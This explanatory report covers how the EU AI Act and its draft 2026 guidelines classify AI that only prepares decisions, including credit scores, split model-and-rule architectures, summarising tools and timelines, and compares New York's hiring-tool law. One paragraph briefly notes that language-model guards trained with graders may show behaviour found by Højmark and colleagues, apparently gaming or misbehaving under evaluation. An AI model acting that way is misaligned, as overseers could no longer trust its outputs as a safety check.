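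*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes another objection, that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If customers learn that a trusted model predicts their bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. If they learn that it predicts the bank will stay sound, they may leave their money there. Either prediction could come true, so the model's choice between them would influence whether the bank fails.

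In the 2026 paper's proposal, the predictor would only calculate what would follow from each possible answer. Separate code would then choose among the answers that would come true if given, using written criteria that others can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. The choice would follow a rule that people wrote, but readers of the forecast would need to know that the number depends partly on that rule.

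The proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse by people. It also measures harm by the best estimate the data allow, not by the true harm, which is unknown. If the data contain no sign that a bank's backups are off, even a perfect predictor of this kind would underestimate the risk of deleting files. An organisation that uses such a limit in ordinary business may encounter these mistakes more often than a predictor with hidden aims.

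The design is also incomplete. The 2026 paper states what the method for separating facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. The 2025 paper suggests adapting existing language models as guards in the short term, and concedes that they are not perfectly reliable. Many of these models were trained with graders, so the replies about the new predictor don't apply to them. An organisation that sets a harm limit today would have to test its guard for the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues found.

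## How the EU AI Act treats AI that only prepares a decision

SCHUFA argued that it merely prepared other companies' decisions. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, exempts from its stricter rules some AI systems that only prepare a decision, but a personal credit score can't qualify. The SCHUFA case, which was decided under privacy rules, depended on whether lenders drew strongly on a score in practice. The AI Act's exemption depends mainly on what a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, intends the system to do. The provider has to settle this before putting the system on the market.

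The Act allows high-risk systems but sets special requirements for them. Annex III lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, in eight areas that include education, employment and asylum. Among these uses are checks on people's creditworthiness and on their eligibility for public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, make sure that the systems work accurately and that people can oversee them.

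### Four ways to qualify for the exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned documents into text.
- It improves finished human work, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision that an official has already made.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking. It must not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
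- It prepares an assessment, for example by finding general legal provisions for an official to consider.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers must interpret these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act exempts such systems because they typically don't "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. Its introductory text explains that this means having no impact on the substance of decision-making, "whether human or automated". A program that applies a fixed rule is a form of automated decision-making, so a provider can't claim the exemption merely because the model's output goes to a program instead of an official.

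The European Commission treats meeting one condition as enough to exempt a system from the high-risk category, with no separate test of how risky the system is. But it also wants providers to interpret each condition by considering whether the system materially influences the decision. A tool could therefore seem to match the wording of a condition and still be high-risk.

### Why most personal risk scores are high-risk

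The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The evaluation must involve prediction, assessment or judgement, so simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A default score meets the definition because it uses a person's data to predict their behaviour.

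This applies even when the score has little influence on the decision. A score that admissions officers barely follow, like the one at the American university, would probably still be high-risk in Europe, because admissions decisions are a use listed in the Act and the score profiles applicants.

Profiling someone other than the applicant also rules out the exemption. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool looks for inconsistent hiring decisions, which the third condition could allow. But it also evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews, so the provider can't use the exemption.

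Some scores avoid the high-risk class because their use is not on the list. In the draft, a system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud doesn't count as credit scoring, even if a lender later uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A system that only sets the price of a loan doesn't count either, and neither does one used solely for holiday loans, which the Commission doesn't consider essential. But the Commission classes a system that flags possible fraud in public benefits as high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop someone's payments. A benefits office could therefore have to meet the full set of high-risk duties for a fraud score similar to one that a bank can use without any of them.

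### The model and the rule together

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition, and the Act's introductory text excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. In the loan example, the model g is an AI system, but the rule f alone is not. If the bank used only its income and default tests, the Act's high-risk duties would not apply, however harsh they were.

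SCHUFA's new score is harder to classify. Anyone can add up the points, but if a statistical method set the points for each criterion, part of the inference took place when the table was made.

A provider might try to exploit this boundary by presenting its model as a mere source of information and leaving the decision to a program that isn't AI. This doesn't work under the Commission's draft, because "split architectures are assessed as a whole". In one of the draft's examples, from border control, an AI module calculates group statistics, such as how often travellers on a particular route overstay in a particular season. A hand-written program then applies these rates to named travellers and flags some of them for further checks. The module's output concerns only groups, and the program isn't an AI system, so neither part is high-risk by itself. Together they are high-risk, because their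 purpose is to assess the risk posed by individual people.

This is an input-only design, and leaving the last step to a fixed rule doesn't change its classification. The example goes further than the bank's loan rule because the AI module never produces a number about any particular person.

A component can still qualify for the exemption if it is separable and its outputs don't materially influence an individual case. For example, a program that transcribes asylum interviews may be exempt as a separate product, but it loses the exemption if it is part of an assistant that also evaluates the applicant's evidence.

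When several organisations supply parts of a system, someone has to be responsible for the whole. A company that sells credit scores is clearly the provider of a scoring system. But a border agency that bought general travel statistics and wrote the flagging rule itself could become the provider, because the Act gives a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

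The same could happen to a bank that asks a general-purpose language model to estimate an applicant's chance of default. But if the model's maker promotes it for every kind of use, the Commission would treat the maker's own product as high-risk, even if a sentence in the terms of service excludes high-risk uses.

### Sorting, summarising and scoring

The next table applies the draft to three tools that an organisation might use on the same application.

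| Tool | Usual classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts documents into fixed folders | Exempt | Ranking documents, hiding any, or labelling some "less useful" |
| Summarises an application | Exempt if neutral | Adding facts, judging credibility, or linking the account to legal criteria |
| Scores an applicant for a fixed rule | High-risk | Using the score only for a purpose that isn't on the list |

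Extracting facts is less obviously a narrow procedural task than sorting documents is. But the Act's introductory text counts turning unstructured data into structured data as one. This seems to cover a tool that reads incomes off payslips, even though a misread income can change the result under the loan rule.

The European Commission's closest example is a chatbot that tells a benefits official facts from the file, such as the applicant's age. The chatbot is exempt because it doesn't evaluate the facts and because the official must review them before deciding. When a fixed rule makes the decision, there may be no official to review the facts, so only the first reason applies. A provider would have a stronger case for exemption if its instructions required a clerk to check the extracted facts before the rule ran.

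The Commission's distinction broadly follows the one between hard information and opinion. For example, labelling a document "less useful" is a value judgement that can affect the whole assessment.

Summaries don't fit this distinction well. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, and one that writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews. The asylum tool would lose the exemption if it added anything the applicant hadn't mentioned, judged their credibility or connected their statements to the legal criteria. None of these conditions covers what a summary leaves out. The Commission does say that a tool that organises asylum files must not leave out any item. A provider could therefore lose the exemption if its tool dropped a medical letter from the file, but perhaps not if it left the letter's most important sentence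 out of a summary.

The Commission can reply that the official still has the original and must review the relevant information in it. That review is a good safeguard in another of the Commission's examples, where the official takes part in the conversation the tool summarises and could notice a missing fact. It is a weaker safeguard when the official relies on a summary to get through a long report, as British asylum caseworkers may have done.

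Relying on the official's review is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's general position on human involvement. Under the draft, a provider can't make a high-risk system low-risk simply by requiring a human to take part, because that doesn't change the system's purpose. High-risk systems need human oversight anyway. A reviewer's role matters only as evidence of what the tool does, such as preparing material for someone else's assessment. Yet the medical summary's exemption depends partly on such a requirement, and a provider can write it into the instructions without knowing whether officials have time to follow it.

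For scores, the examples are more consistent. The Commission classes these systems as high-risk:

- a system that gives people a credit score from their income and payment behaviour;
- a system that predicts fraud or long-term dependency among people applying for benefits;
- a system that sets priorities for limited hours of home care;
- a system that flags individual travellers as likely irregular migrants.

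A credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even if another company makes the lending decision. The classification doesn't depend on how much weight each lender gives the score, so it avoids the problem Genicot identified in the SCHUFA ruling.

### Too strict for some tools, too easy to claim for others

The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in its commentary *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect and that it brings obligations of its own.

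Under the draft, a small difference between tools can determine whether they are exempt or high-risk. A tool that gives a benefits official general references to the law may be exempt, while a chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk. A program that highlights word-for-word differences between two statements by an asylum seeker can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it evaluates whether the differences matter. To keep the exemption, a provider could remove a feature that would have helped officials notice mistakes. But a feature that evaluates which differences matter can also mislead officials, which is a reason to test it more strictly.

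The Commission also exempts some tools that can do serious harm. For example, it describes translating a benefits application as a necessary step that is not decisive for eligibility. But if a translation turns "I can't work" into "I don't work", the official may refuse the benefit for a reason the applicant never gave.

Critics can also object that providers classify their own systems. A provider that claims the exemption must write an assessment that describes the system's purpose, identifies the condition it meets and explains why it doesn't profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. No authority has to approve the assessment first. Authorities can, however, ask to see it, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

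The classification is itself a rule-based decision that depends on an input from an interested party. A provider has a reason to describe its system as preparatory, just as the European bank's loan officers had a reason to enter lower debts. But authorities can compare the provider's description with the system's sales materials and instructions, which partly define its intended purpose under the Act. If a company calls its tool a neutral summariser in the assessment but advertises that it spots weak claims, an inspector can see the contradiction. The database should also help, because inspectors can draw a random sample from the registered systems, although they would still miss a provider that never registered.

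*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a similar complaint about the Act's separate rules for the most advanced AI models. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### When the rules start to apply

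The Commission released the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It accepted comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The final version had apparently not appeared by late November. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which reports on an 18 November meeting about the Act, doesn't list the guidelines among the topics discussed. Any of the examples could therefore still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

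The duties will also apply later than planned. For the uses in Annex III, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, partly attributes the postponement to a delay in the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. Only one of these standards had appeared by then.

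Until December 2027, people whom lenders score with AI will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national laws such as Germany's section 37a. From then on, certain organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess how the systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them.

Systems in use before the Act's transition date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe an update as minor, even if it moves many applicants across a lender's cut-off.

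### New York's test for hiring scores

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, depends much more on how employers use a score. It covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool needs a recent independent audit for bias and must notify candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the test if the employer does one of three things:

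- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Suppose an employer hires anyone who has a driving licence, two years' experience and a score of at least 60 from an AI model. The score then decides the result for every candidate who has the licence and the experience. But the employer doesn't rely on the score alone, and no condition outweighs the others, because failing any of them leads to rejection. The law would therefore apply only if rejecting one of these candidates for a low score counts as overruling a conclusion, which is debatable.

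In the EU, the same tool would be high-risk however much weight its score carried in the decision, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use and the tool profiles candidates. New York's test suits a manager who weighs several pieces of evidence better than it suits a fixed rule, because under a fixed rule one input can decide most cases without outweighing any other.
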